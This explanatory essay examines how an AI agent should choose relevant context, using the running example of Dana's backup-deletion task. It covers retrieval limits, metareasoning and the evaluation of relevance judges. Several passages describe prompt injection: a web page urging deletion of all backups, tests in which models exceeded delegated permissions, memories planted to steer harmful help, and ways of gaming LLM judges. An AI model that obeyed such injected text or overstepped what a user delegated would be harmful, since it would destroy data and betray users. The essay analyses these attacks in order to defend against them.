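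The theory's five parameters describe how information passes from one party to another but not what the recipient does with it, and this gap matters for agents. If the same agent helped Dana arrange medical leave in March and manages storage in June, it already holds the record, so using the record for the second job involves no new flow. Nissenbaum reports being "increasingly persuaded" by the computer scientist Anupam Datta that the theory should have a sixth parameter for use. Approving the storage job in advance is also difficult, because the approver can't simply go through a list of files. *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies contextual integrity to document retrieval, observes that an agent chooses its searches as it goes, so nobody knows beforehand which documents it will touch.

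Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, extend the theory from sharing information to acting on it. A prompt injection is an attempt to control an agent through text it reads while working. The paper treats any action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whatever the action affects. The terms of the flow become the authority for the action, which for a personal agent means what the user has delegated to it.

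| Parameter | Reading the record of Dana's leave | Deleting every backup on the web page's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The personnel department | The page's author |
| Recipient | The agent | The company's backup system |
| Subject | Dana | The company's customers |
| Type | Health information | Irreversible deletion |
| Terms | For arranging leave | None, since Dana delegated only the deletion of old snapshots |

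This gives better answers than the usual defence, which is to have the agent ignore any instruction that arrives inside data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. If the approval is real, an agent that disregards everything in the email will refuse a refund it should have paid. The same rule would make Dana's agent disregard the legal team.

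They also tested whether models respect the limits of what a user has delegated. When the user asked an email assistant only for a summary, it should never have replied to anyone. Llama 3.3 70B replied in about half of the cases, and a version trained to resist prompt injections replied in more than 85%. In another experiment, models treated permission for one request in a message as covering a different request in up to 65% of cases. Both results suggest that recognising suspicious text is a different skill from keeping track of what the agent may do.

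Even an agent with that skill must judge whether an action is legitimate, and people can manipulate that judgement too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can stop every such attempt without also blocking some legitimate requests. If someone makes a false claim that would justify the action if true, an agent with no independent evidence can't tell it from a true claim, so it must sometimes be fooled or sometimes refuse a genuine request.

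The argument is convincing for an agent that has only the text in front of it, but companies can add other safeguards. If the legal team kept a register of holds that outsiders couldn't edit, and the backup system refused to delete anything on it, fooling the agent with a false story wouldn't be enough to get held data deleted. It is also unclear from the argument how many genuine requests a strict policy would block, and Dana might happily accept a few blocked requests.

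It does affect the choice between the three readings of the request. An agent that accepts more kinds of reasons for going beyond its instructions gives people more ways to deceive it. This is another reason to let considerations about other people restrain the agent but not extend its powers. A false claim could then waste Dana's time but couldn't get anything deleted.

### Part of relevance, or a separate test?

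Legal scholars have argued about whether these limits belong to relevance itself. James Bradley Thayer, writing in 1898, thought that logic and experience determine relevance, and that the law only decides which relevant evidence to exclude. James Fitzjames Stephen had called hearsay irrelevant, although he admitted that a policeman would be negligent to ignore it. John Henry Wigmore held that evidence needs some "plus value" beyond ordinary relevance to be legally relevant. Critics complained that Stephen and Wigmore had mixed policy into a question of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy partly defends Stephen on the ground that "irrelevant" can also mean that one *ought* not to take something into account in a certain way.

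If developers combine authority with everything else in one score, a text can make up for a lack of authority by scoring high on something else. Suppose the web page gets 0.9 for its bearing on the deletion and 0 for authority, while a note from Dana's manager gets 0.3 and 0.5. The page averages 0.45 and the note 0.40, so the page ranks higher, and whoever wrote it could raise its score further by making it more specific to the task. If authority were a separate test, the page's 0 would bar it from directing the agent, whatever its other score.

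Separate tests are also easier to inspect. *The Shape of Context in Agentic Authorization*, a blog post on access control, argues that models are useful for gathering and summarising evidence, but a fixed policy that people can read and test should decide whether to permit the action. In its example, someone asks an agent to reconcile an invoice but not to pay it. The finance system has to receive that limit so that it refuses a payment even if an agent along the way proposes one.

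Fixed rules will sometimes give the wrong answer. Jeremy Bentham opposed nearly all rules that exclude relevant evidence, because they keep the truth from the court. Frederick Schauer replies that people reason imperfectly, so following a rule may produce fewer mistakes overall than judging each case afresh. According to the encyclopedia, there is no strong evidence either way about courts. Developers could test this for agents by running the same cases with and without a rule.

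The separation can't be complete, because authority is part of what gives some texts their bearing. The legal email matters only because the legal team can order the company to keep records. In Cooper's terms, the proof that snapshot 12 must stay needs the further premise that the legal team has this power. So the software that judges bearing needs information about who wrote a text. But whether the agent may use a text and whether its author may direct the agent can remain separate questions.

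Someone or something also has to examine a text in order to exclude it. Some scholars therefore doubt the point of excluding evidence when a judge sits without a jury, since judges can't forget what they have just read. Agents have an advantage here because one program can screen the candidates while the model that acts never sees the rejected ones, much as a judge keeps evidence from a jury. Often the screening program needn't read the text either. The personnel record's location and owner are enough to rule it out for a storage job, so that check can come before anything judges whether the record bears on the job. Limits on whose instructions to follow have to be applied last, through a label that stays with the text in the agent's context, because the web page may still be worth reading for its facts. If the screening program is itself a language model, though, a manipulative text might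 mislead it as well.

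## How can an agent find what matters without reading everything?

Dana's agent could tell that the legal team's email bears on the deletion if it read the email, but it first has to choose what to read. The embedding model processed every passage in the store to build the index, but it did so before anyone proposed deleting a snapshot. The index therefore records what each text resembles, not which actions the text would affect.

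Robot designers met this difficulty as part of the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term in 1969 for a narrow problem in logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a programmer writes one formula for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. A program can't deduce from these that an object painted blue is still blue after someone moves it. The programmer would have to add a formula for nearly everything that each action leaves unchanged, or almost 100,000 formulas for 100 actions and 1,000 properties. Logicians have more or less solved this problem by letting programs assume that nothing changes without evidence that it has.

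Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the wider question of how a machine can tell which of the many things it knows bear on what it is about to do. *Cognitive Wheels* (Dennett, 1984) describes three robots that each have to rescue their spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The first pulls out the wagon that holds the battery. It knows the bomb is on the same wagon, but hasn't worked out that the bomb will come out too. The second tries to deduce every consequence of its plan, and its bomb explodes just after it proves that pulling the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, and its bomb explodes while it is still working through thousands of irrelevant ones.

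An agent that reads only the three most similar texts is like the first robot, one that reads the entire archive is like the second, and one that asks a model to rate every text in it is like the third.

Most early AI programs used what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy: they reconsidered only what the goal directly involved. A robot fetching a teacup would update the cup's position but overlook any spoon in it. Dana's agent would overlook Harlow in the same way. Fast search doesn't remove the problem. As the encyclopedia points out, a search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but it's a mystery how a machine would work out that bananas and mandolins mattered to its task.

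### Searching as an action with a price

Russell and Wefald, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), treat thinking as one of the things an agent can do. At each moment the agent either acts or deliberates, and it should deliberate only if this is likely to improve its eventual action by more than the delay costs. The same rule can cover a search of a document store:

$$\text{net value of a search}=\text{expected gain}-\text{cost}$$

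The expected gain from a search is the value of information. In the earlier example, a snapshot has a 2% chance of being under a legal hold, a wrong deletion loses 200, and a search that finds nine out of ten holds is worth 3.6. If we subtract 0.5 for the effort of each search, the first has a net value of 3.1. If it finds nothing, the chance of a hold falls to about 0.2%, and a second, independent search of the same quality is worth only 0.37, so the agent should stop. If a wrong deletion lost 2,000, the second search would be worth 3.7, and the agent should stop only before the third. This calculation gives an answer to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking", and the answer depends on how much a mistake would lose.

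Planning the best sequence of searches could take longer than the searches themselves. A page on CogSci Summaries describes two shortcuts from Russell and Wefald's work. The agent evaluates one step at a time and assumes that it will act right after that step. These shortcuts fail when texts are useful only together. Each of the two lawsuit memos discussed earlier was worth 0 alone, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would never search for the first.

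Fodor had a more basic objection to answers of this kind. Everyone agrees that a machine must limit its thinking, but this doesn't explain where the limit should go. To estimate what a search is worth, the agent needs some idea of what it might find. A company that knows how often its snapshots turn out to be under a hold can estimate the value of checking for holds without opening any email, but it can't do the same for a danger nobody has thought of. Dana's agent can therefore use metareasoning to decide how long to look for a hold, but it needs some other way to come up with the idea of looking for one.

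### Similarity as a first stage

The strongest argument for similarity search is that it quickly reduces a huge store to a short list. Comparing a query with a million passages takes 384 million multiplications if each embedding has 384 numbers, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second or less. A language model judging the same passages, at 800 tokens each, would have to read 800 million tokens. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured median search times of 0.19 to 1.47 seconds in four agent memory systems. The same query on the same index also gives the same ranking, so a developer can reproduce a mistake and study it. In Dana's case, similarity search found the current list of snapshots, which the agent certainly needs.

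Many systems therefore use similarity to pick candidates and a slower model to rerank them. The trouble is that the second stage sees only what the first stage returns:

$$P(\text{admitted})=P(\text{candidate})\times P(\text{kept}\mid\text{candidate})$$

In the earlier tests with indirect questions, plain search returned the decisive fact only 6.4% of the time, so even a perfect reranker could not have selected it more often. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that stronger reasoning later can't recover evidence that a search filtered out early. A longer list of candidates helps, but only up to a point. A list of 100 would have included the note about blood pressure but missed the one about asthma.

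A text can also become less likely to be retrieved over time, even if nobody changes it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes "functional forgetting", in which an old memory stays in the store but newer ones push it too far down the ranking for the agent to reach.

### Which sets of texts can one search return?

Similarity search has a mathematical limit too. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a store of *n* documents from which someone might want any set of *k*. For each set, some query must score all its members above all the other documents by a margin. Queries for different sets then have to lie a minimum distance apart, and a space with *d* dimensions has room for only so many of them. If all embeddings have length 1 and the required gap in score is 2γ, then:

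$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}$$

The left side is the number of possible sets. With a gap of 0.2, an embedding needs at least 52 numbers to return every possible set of 10 from a million documents, and at least 425 to return every set of 100. An embedding of 384 numbers is therefore too short to return every set of 100, regardless of the training text.

Weller and colleagues built a simple test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short documents about what people like and questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. BM25, the keyword formula, was nearly perfect. On a smaller version of the test, however, its score dropped by more than 89% when the researchers replaced the items in the documents with synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, read all 46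 documents of the small version at once and answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while the best embedding model got fewer than 60% of the correct documents into its top two.

The theorem doesn't fully explain these failures. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the small test, 12 dimensions were enough, but real models with far more dimensions failed. The theorem also shows that some sets of documents can't be retrieved without showing which ones, and it applies only to a single query, whereas Dana's agent could fetch the list with one search and the legal email with another. The agent's main problem is that nothing in the first query points to the email, and a longer embedding wouldn't change that.

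BRIGHT, a set of 1,384 real queries, comes closer to this problem. *QReason* (2026) explains that surface similarity isn't enough, so a system must infer how a query and a document are connected. In one example from *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a robot programmer can't see any debugging messages, and the useful document is a start-up file whose default setting hides them. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports that, for part of the test, annotators also added web pages that were on topic but didn't meet the need.

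A perfect ranking on BRIGHT would score 100. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) lists scores of 14.5 for BM25, 24.4 for ReasonIR and 28.9 for DIVER. The last two are embedding models trained for such queries. The survey reports 38.1 for ReasonEmbed, a newer model. Training helps, but these models still rank many useful documents too low. BRIGHT's queries also describe the problem that the document solves, whereas Dana's request doesn't hint at a legal problem.

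### Searching from the proposed action

An agent can get better search terms by provisionally choosing an action and then asking what would make it wrong. Dennett uses a similar test for intelligence. Someone making a turkey sandwich at midnight can ask whether they would have acted the same way if they had been told the turkey was poisoned. They don't normally think about poison, but learning of it would change their plan.

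Dana's agent might propose to "permanently delete snapshot 12". A model could list reasons not to do this: someone must keep the records, the snapshot is the only copy, a later backup depends on it, or Dana wanted to be asked. The agent would then run a separate search for each reason. The query "orders to keep customer records" has far more in common with the legal team's email than "delete old snapshots to free storage" does.

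This method is promising, but there is little direct evidence for it. One memory system in the earlier tests could search up to fifteen times and still did badly, so allowing more searches is not enough. The model could also leave important reasons off its list, and the list could go on forever. For common actions, a company could write the list once and have people correct it after each mistake. For other actions, metareasoning could limit the list.

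There is better evidence that agents benefit from more flexible ways to search. Li and colleagues let agents search raw files with ordinary command-line tools, without embeddings. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test in which agents combine many small clues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% this way and 69.0% with an embedding search, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agents made better use of the documents they found, by looking up exact phrases and searching for names they came across. Finding more of the right documents was not the main source of the gain. Searching this way would help Dana's agent get from "Harlow" in the list to the legal email, if it saw a reason to follow the name.

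### Filing texts by what they affect

Software could also do some of the work when a text arrives. When the legal team sends its email, the software could attach the order to Harlow's customer record, and each snapshot could carry links to the customers whose data it contains. Before deleting snapshot 12, the agent would follow the link to Harlow and find the order, without comparing any wording. Dana's request to be asked first applies to a kind of action, so the software would attach it to every irreversible command. Kwon and Bang's object-bound memories worked similarly, although their experiment assumed that every link was correct.

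*WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses more general links in the game *Minecraft*. An earlier agent, MrSteve, compared a task such as "obtain beef" with images it had stored, so it could remember seeing a cow without connecting the cow to the task. In WISE, a model that interprets images adds a link recording that cows can provide beef. When the agent needs beef, it follows the link to the place where it last saw a cow. Cheng and Chen report a 30% increase in success over MrSteve on sequences of tasks with scarce resources, and 26.4% less time to finish them. WISE also explores differently and reorders its tasks, so the links account for only part of the improvement. Its links record what an object makes possible, but Dana's agent also needs links to what an order forbids.

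Some systems combine links with similarity. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AssoMem*, found that similarity search gets worse as a store accumulates near-identical items, such as notes from repeated meetings. Their system links each remark to a clue, such as a project or an event, and recalculates the remark's importance for every question. It beat other methods by about 25% on average. But it finds clues by their similarity to the question, so it could still miss a remark filed under "Harlow dispute" if the question doesn't resemble that clue.

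Filing by use revives Patrick Wilson's idea of an index by usefulness, which he thought would take too much labour and guesswork. Language models can now do much of the labour, but the guesswork remains. Software reading the legal email in March might link it to "invoices" and "contracts" but not to database snapshots.

An agent could also keep a record of its past decisions, noting for each one the action, whether it was reversible, whose data it affected and which fact the decision depended on. Before a new deletion, it would look up earlier deletions of customer data and see that one decision had depended on a legal hold. The record wouldn't show whether a hold applies now, but it would give the agent a reason to check. These short fields would probably work better than full descriptions of each situation, which did worse in the simulated household than the action's words alone.

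### Asking a model what is useful

A language model can read each candidate and judge whether it would help. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to do this. Researchers can compare a model's answers with and without a text, or measure whether the text makes the correct answer more probable. If nobody knows the correct answer, a strong model can draft one and judge the texts against the draft. For an agent, it is better to judge whether a text could change what the agent should do. The model should also see the candidates together, because the list and the legal email are decisive only as a pair.

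Judging 100 candidates of 800 tokens each means reading 80,000 tokens, so a model normally judges only the texts that a less compute-intensive search has returned. Training the search's embedding model on a strong model's judgements moves useful texts closer to the queries they help with, so the initial search may stop missing them. According to Zhang, Tang and colleagues, however, most systems that learn from the results of their searches train the model that writes the queries and leave the search engine unchanged.

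MemGate, which Zhang and colleagues introduce in *Beyond Similarity*, trains a small network to decide which memories should influence a task. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary similarity search returns some candidate memories.
2. For each candidate, the network takes the embeddings of the query and the memory, along with their number-by-number product.
3. It outputs a mask, which is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the memory's embedding by it.
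4. The software recalculates the cosine with the masked embedding and keeps the memories with the highest scores.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the request (3, 4) and the passage (4, 3) had a cosine of 0.96. If the mask is (1, 0), the passage becomes (4, 0) and the cosine drops to 0.60. The network learned its masks from 1,640 artificial examples, each with a query, a memory that should influence the answer and one that should not. Training also penalised it for masking the memories that should influence the answer.

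These are the failure rates, in percent, for GPT-4o-mini in OpenClaw, a personal agent:

| Failure | No memory | Memory by similarity | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a memory from an unrelated part of the user's life | – | 27.0 | 3.5 |
| Agreeing with the user's mistaken beliefs | 25.0 | 33.5 | 31.5 |
| Choosing unsafe tool settings because of the user's personality | 48.6 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
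| Helping with a harmful request that planted memories made look innocent | 2.5 | 16.8 | 4.4 |

The gate nearly eliminated the first kind of failure and had little effect on the second. The score on questions about past conversations rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the gate wasn't blocking everything. It added 0.12 seconds to a median search of 1.47 seconds. Giving the agent more memories generally made the failures more common again.

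MemGate is good evidence that a system can keep out similar but inappropriate memories with little compute. It might well learn to reject the web page with instructions to delete every backup. But it only reranks what the similarity search returned, so it could not bring in the legal email. It also relies on the user's query, which in Dana's case contains nothing about customers or legal duties. Developers could give it the proposed action instead, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

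### Why not load everything?

If the whole store fits in the context, the agent can read all of it instead of searching. Gemini did this with the 46 short documents in the small version of LIMIT and got a perfect score. This may be the simplest solution for a personal assistant with a few hundred notes.

Reading everything doesn't work for a company's archive. The million passages mentioned above would fill a million-token window 800 times over. Belcak and colleagues found that long contexts also make each generated token several times as expensive. Accuracy can suffer even when everything fits. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* notes that performance can drop sharply depending on the length of the context, the position of the evidence and the difficulty of the task. In the test by He and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna scored six points lower with the entire history than with retrieval,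 a fairly small loss that may shrink further.

Loading everything would also put Dana's medical record and the web page in the model's context. The legal email would be there too, but the agent could still fail to heed it among thousands of other texts.

A compromise is to load every constraint and search for the rest. Five hundred standing orders and requests of 40 tokens each would take 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token context window. Someone would have to recognise each constraint when it arrived, but wouldn't have to predict which actions it would affect.

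### The snapshot example, step by step

These methods fail in different ways, so an agent can combine them. Suppose the list shows three old snapshots. Number 9 holds test data, number 12 holds Harlow's records, and nobody recorded what is in number 15.

1. The agent searches by similarity for material on the task, leaving out files it has no permission to use. It finds the outdated guide, the web page and the list.
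2. It drafts specific actions, which are to delete snapshots 9, 12 and 15, but doesn't carry them out.
3. It follows the links from each action and object. Deletion is irreversible, which leads to Dana's request to be asked first. Snapshot 12 leads to Harlow and then to the legal team's email.
4. It asks what would make each deletion wrong and searches for the answers. This gives it a second chance to find the email if nobody filed it under Harlow.
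5. A model judges the candidates together and keeps those that could change the decision. It drops the guide as outdated and any forwarded copies of the email. Authority checks prevent the web page from directing the agent.
6. The agent keeps searching until another search would cost more than it is likely to gain.

The agent should stop and ask Dana if it has been told to, or if it still has a doubt that could change its choice and asking is worth the interruption. Suppose interrupting Dana carries a penalty of 1 and the other figures are the same as before.

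| Snapshot | What the agent knows | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | One search found no hold, so the chance of one is about 0.2% | Ask, because Dana requested it |
| 12 | The list and the email show that the company must keep it | Keep it and tell Dana why |
| 15 | Contents unknown, with perhaps a 10% chance of a hold | Ask, because the answer could change the decision |

Based on the calculation alone, the agent would delete snapshot 9 without asking, since removing the remaining doubt is worth only 0.41. It should ask because of Dana's earlier request. If Dana had since written "no need to check with me", the agent could delete snapshot 9 immediately. It should still ask about snapshot 15, because deleting it without asking would lose 11 on average, keeping it would gain nothing, and learning whether a hold applies is worth 9.

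The agent can put all of this in one message, along with an offer to move snapshot 12 to archive storage to free up disk space. Dana can approve the deletion of snapshot 9 and may know what is in snapshot 15, but only the legal team can release snapshot 12. If Dana doesn't reply, the agent leaves all three where they are.

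## How can a standard of relevance be tested?

The procedure for Dana's snapshots needs testing even though it looks sensible, because experts on searching have been wrong before about what would work. In the 1950s, librarians and engineers argued fiercely about how to index technical reports, but they had hardly any data. Cyril Cleverdon, at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, tested three traditional library schemes against a newer method that described each report with single words. All four performed about equally well, which surprised their supporters.

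Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, traces the usual way of testing search systems to Cleverdon's experiments. Every system searches the same collection of texts for the same set of questions. People judge which texts are relevant to each question, and the tester uses these judgements, called labels, to calculate each system's precision and recall.

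In Cleverdon's second round of tests, aeronautics researchers supplied the problems behind their recent papers and judged which references were relevant to those problems. These judges knew what they needed the texts for. Later testers mostly used stand-ins, such as subject specialists, librarians or students, because people with a real need are the hardest to recruit.

TREC, which a US government institute has run since 1992, has collections too large to label completely, so it uses a method called pooling. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* describes how assessors judge only the texts that at least one participating system ranked highly, for example in its top 100, and testers count all other texts as irrelevant. The paper cites evidence that this is fair to systems that did not contribute to the pool, but all those systems were searching by topic. If every contributor missed a text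 like the legal team's email, no assessor would read it, and a better system that found it later would get no credit.

One way to find such texts is to check a sample of the documents that a search did not return. In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron studied two lawyers who were using 40,000 documents to defend a company. Paralegals kept searching until the lawyers thought they had enough on each issue. Blair and Maron then had the lawyers judge a sample of the documents that the searches had missed. The searches had found only about 20% of the relevant documents, though 79% of the documents they returned were relevant. Saracevic notes that researchers have since abandoned this kind of failure analysis because it takes so much time.

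### Do the judges agree?

The first recorded test of retrieval systems, in the early 1950s, failed because the judges disagreed. Two rival groups searched the same 15,000 documents to answer 98 requests and judged the results. Even after considering each other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9% of the relevant documents. Later testers avoided the problem by using one judge per question.

Agreement on relevance between different groups of judges is around 30%, according to Saracevic, although experts in laboratory conditions can reach 80% or more. The same person's judgement can also change. In a 1964 experiment, 46 professionals judged the same reports twice, a month apart, and their two judgements of full texts matched only 54% of the time.

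Surprisingly, this hardly affects which systems come out ahead. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, scored TREC systems with labels from different judges and found that the rankings of systems were very similar. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated the exercise for a modern collection with short passages and four grades of relevance. The original and new judges gave the same grade only about 15% of the time. They compared the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau:

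$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs of systems in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau was 0.897, so the two sets of labels disagreed about which system was better in only about 5% of pairs.

Much of this stability comes from averaging over many questions, because one judge's leniency or odd reading is as likely to help one system as another. But Saracevic notes that rankings do change when testers count only highly relevant documents, and that they differ a lot on individual questions. Both exceptions matter for an agent like Dana's, which needs one highly relevant document for one decision.

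Averaging also can't correct a mistake that all the judges share. If they all take "relevant" to mean "on the topic", they will all reject the legal email, and the rankings will be stable because every judge measured only topical similarity.

Judges disagree partly because they imagine different situations. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one of Parry and colleagues' judges pictured someone wondering how the condition would affect a sibling's speech. The other pictured a medical reader who already knew the definitions and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, but they make different passages useful. A relevance label is therefore incomplete unless it records the situation the judge had in mind.

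### Language models as judges

Human labels are expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models to produce them. In a 2024 TREC test, a ranking of systems based on labels from UMBRELA, a tool that has a language model grade passages, had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.89 with the ranking based on human labels. The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace human labels for ranking systems against each other.

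In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) point out that the bad systems in the test raised this figure, since any judge can tell a bad system from a good one. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two sets of labels ranked roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems in opposite orders. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because people had provided labels for only 27 questions.

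A developer can also game such a judge. Clarke's team collected the top results of 15 searches and had GPT-4o grade them, much as the official judge would. Their system came 5th by the model's labels and 28th by people's. Clarke and Dietz then simulated every system reranking its results with UMBRELA. This improved the systems according to the human labels, but UMBRELA was no longer a valid test of them. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by its labels and only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's. An agent developer would make the same mistake by using one model both to choose the context and to grade the choice.

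Model judges can also share the weakness of similarity search. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*. The models rated 19% to 45% of passages as relevant when people had not. The researchers then added one sentence to irrelevant passages. For the query "do goldfish grow", inserting the query itself often got a passage the top grade, although two of the models were fairly resistant. Inserting a sentence that answered the question in different words, by describing "orange cyprinids" that keep increasing in size, rarely did. A judge like this would give the legal email a low grade for the same reason that the email gets a low cosine similarity score.

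Larger models may do better, but using more of them does not reliably solve the problem. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), twelve models and a human voter each chose the better of two chatbot responses. Even when all twelve models agreed, the voter agreed with them just 60.6% of the time. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that model labels reproduced the human ranking of search systems on some measures but not on recall among the top ten results, which is vital for a decision like Dana's.

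### What a label leaves out

Better judges would not solve the whole problem, because each label covers only one request and one text. Voorhees acknowledges that this method assumes that topical similarity can stand in for relevance, that each document's relevance is independent of the others, that all relevant documents are equally desirable, and that the user's need doesn't change.

Relevance to the action breaks these assumptions. Suppose Dana's request and the legal email stay exactly the same while something else changes.

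| What changes | Does the email bear on what to do with snapshot 12? |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes, the agent should keep the snapshot |
| Options: the agent can only move it to archive storage | No, archiving is fine whether or not a hold applies |
| Goal: Dana wants only an estimate of the space it uses | No |
| Knowledge: the agent has already checked a register of holds | No, the email adds nothing |
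| Other texts: the snapshot list is missing | Not by itself, because the agent can't tell whose records the snapshot contains |

A judge who saw only the request and the email would have to give the same label in all five cases. More detailed grades don't help. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), a passage earns the top grade if it covers at least four parts of a long request. A broad guide to managing snapshots would therefore outrank a single sentence that forbids deleting one of them.

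Voorhees replies to critics that test collections only need to show which system is better, not how good each one is. This defence works well when labels are noisy, but poorly when they measure something other than what the tester cares about, because the comparison will then favour the wrong system.

### Removing texts to see what changes

A tester can avoid labels by changing the agent's context and watching what the agent does. In an ablation, the tester removes one item and runs the agent again. The utility formulas for question answering similarly compare answers with and without a text.

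Suppose an idealised agent scores 1 for keeping snapshot 12 and 0 for deleting it. The agent keeps the snapshot only if it has both the legal email and the list.

| Context | Score |
|---|---|
| Empty | 0 |
| Email only | 0 |
| List only | 0 |
| Email and list | 1 |

Suppose two texts produce a gain of 1 together but 0 alone. Both look worthless when each is added to an empty context. Removing either from the pair loses 1, so each seems to account for the whole gain, and their credits add up to 2 instead of 1.

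The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such credit in 1953. Imagine adding the texts one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much each one changes the score when it arrives. A text's Shapley value is its average change:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* texts, *S* is the set that arrived before text *i*, and *v* is the agent's score with a given set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in *S* come before *i*. With two texts there are two orders. The email adds 0 if it arrives first and 1 if it arrives second, so its value is the average, 0.5. The list's value is also 0.5, so the credits now add up to 1.

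Duplicates cause more trouble. If the context contains the list and two copies of the email, removing either copy doesn't change what the agent does, because the other remains. A developer who tested each text separately and then discarded every text that made no difference would throw out both copies, and the agent would delete the snapshot.

Shapley values avoid this problem. Each copy completes the set in one of the six possible orders and the list completes it in four, so each copy gets 1/6 and the list gets 2/3. But these values don't determine what the agent should admit. The second copy gets credit even though the agent would do just as well without it, and the list's credit has risen from 1/2 only because somebody forwarded an email. A better way to decide what to admit is to remove texts one at a time, rerunning the agent after each removal, until removing any more would change the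 action. The texts left are the practical counterpart of Cooper's minimal premise set.

Exact Shapley values also require a run for every possible set of texts, so 20 texts need over a million runs. Testers can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which texts can be added.

A real agent may also act differently on two runs with the same context. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReplayLens*, correct for this by making two fresh calls in each condition. They measure how often decisions differ between the conditions and subtract how often they differ within a condition. If an agent deletes the snapshot half the time whether or not it has the email, its decisions will differ in 50% of comparisons both between and within conditions, so the corrected effect is 0.

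Removing a text (ablation) can show that it matters without showing which part matters. In five trials, Xu and colleagues trained two kinds of simple memory system to match each other's decisions both with their full records and with none, so a test of memory against no memory could not have told them apart. Rearranging the records without altering any of them changed none of one kind's decisions but 54% to 80% of the other's.

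A tester could check the legal email the same way, by replacing "Harlow" with the name of a customer who has no records in snapshot 12. If the agent still refused to delete the snapshot, it was probably reacting to the email's stern tone rather than to the order.

### Replaying a decision

Changes in behaviour are easier to detect from the probabilities a model gives to its possible actions. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used these probabilities to decide which memories an agent should keep. After each task in a simulated household or online shop, the agent chose up to five decisions that had mattered and wrote a lesson from each. The software then replayed each decision with and without its lesson, keeping everything else the same.

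They measured the size of the change by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *P* gives the action probabilities without the lesson, *P*′ gives them with it, and *M* is the average of the two, then:

$$D(P,P')=\frac12\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\frac12\sum_a P'(a)\log_2\frac{P'(a)}{M(a)}$$

The result is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no action in common. It was close to 0 for most of the 2,785 lessons from the household, so the agent had written down many plausible lessons that made almost no difference to what it did.

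The lessons that did make a difference were not always good ones. Some made a successful action less likely or a mistake more likely. Yin and colleagues therefore added a check on direction, which kept a lesson only if it supported a decision that the agent had rated as good or steered it away from one it had rated as bad. These are the success rates on 402 new household tasks:

| Lessons the agent kept | Tasks completed |
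|---|---|
| None | 61.19% |
| All | 73.38% |
| Those with a large enough effect | 74.88% |
| Those with a large enough effect in the right direction | 96.27% |

Selecting lessons by the size of their effect was hardly better than keeping all of them. Nearly all the improvement came from also checking the direction of the effect.

Two features of the method limit what it could do for Dana. The agent decided in hindsight which of its own actions had been good, so a mistake it never noticed would count as a success. In the household, the software compared only the first token of each action, roughly its verb, so it could not have distinguished "delete snapshot 9" from "delete snapshot 12".

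### Influence and justified influence

A text influenced the agent if it changed the agent's action, but judging whether it *should* have changed the action requires a standard for what the agent ought to do.

Suppose snapshot 12 is under a hold. The legal email lowers the probability that the agent deletes it from 0.9 to 0.1. In another run, the web page that tells readers to delete every backup raises that probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 both times, so the two texts have equal influence. To tell them apart, the tester has to assign a utility *U* to each action:

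$$\Delta U=\sum_a\big[P'(a)-P(a)\big]\,U(a)$$

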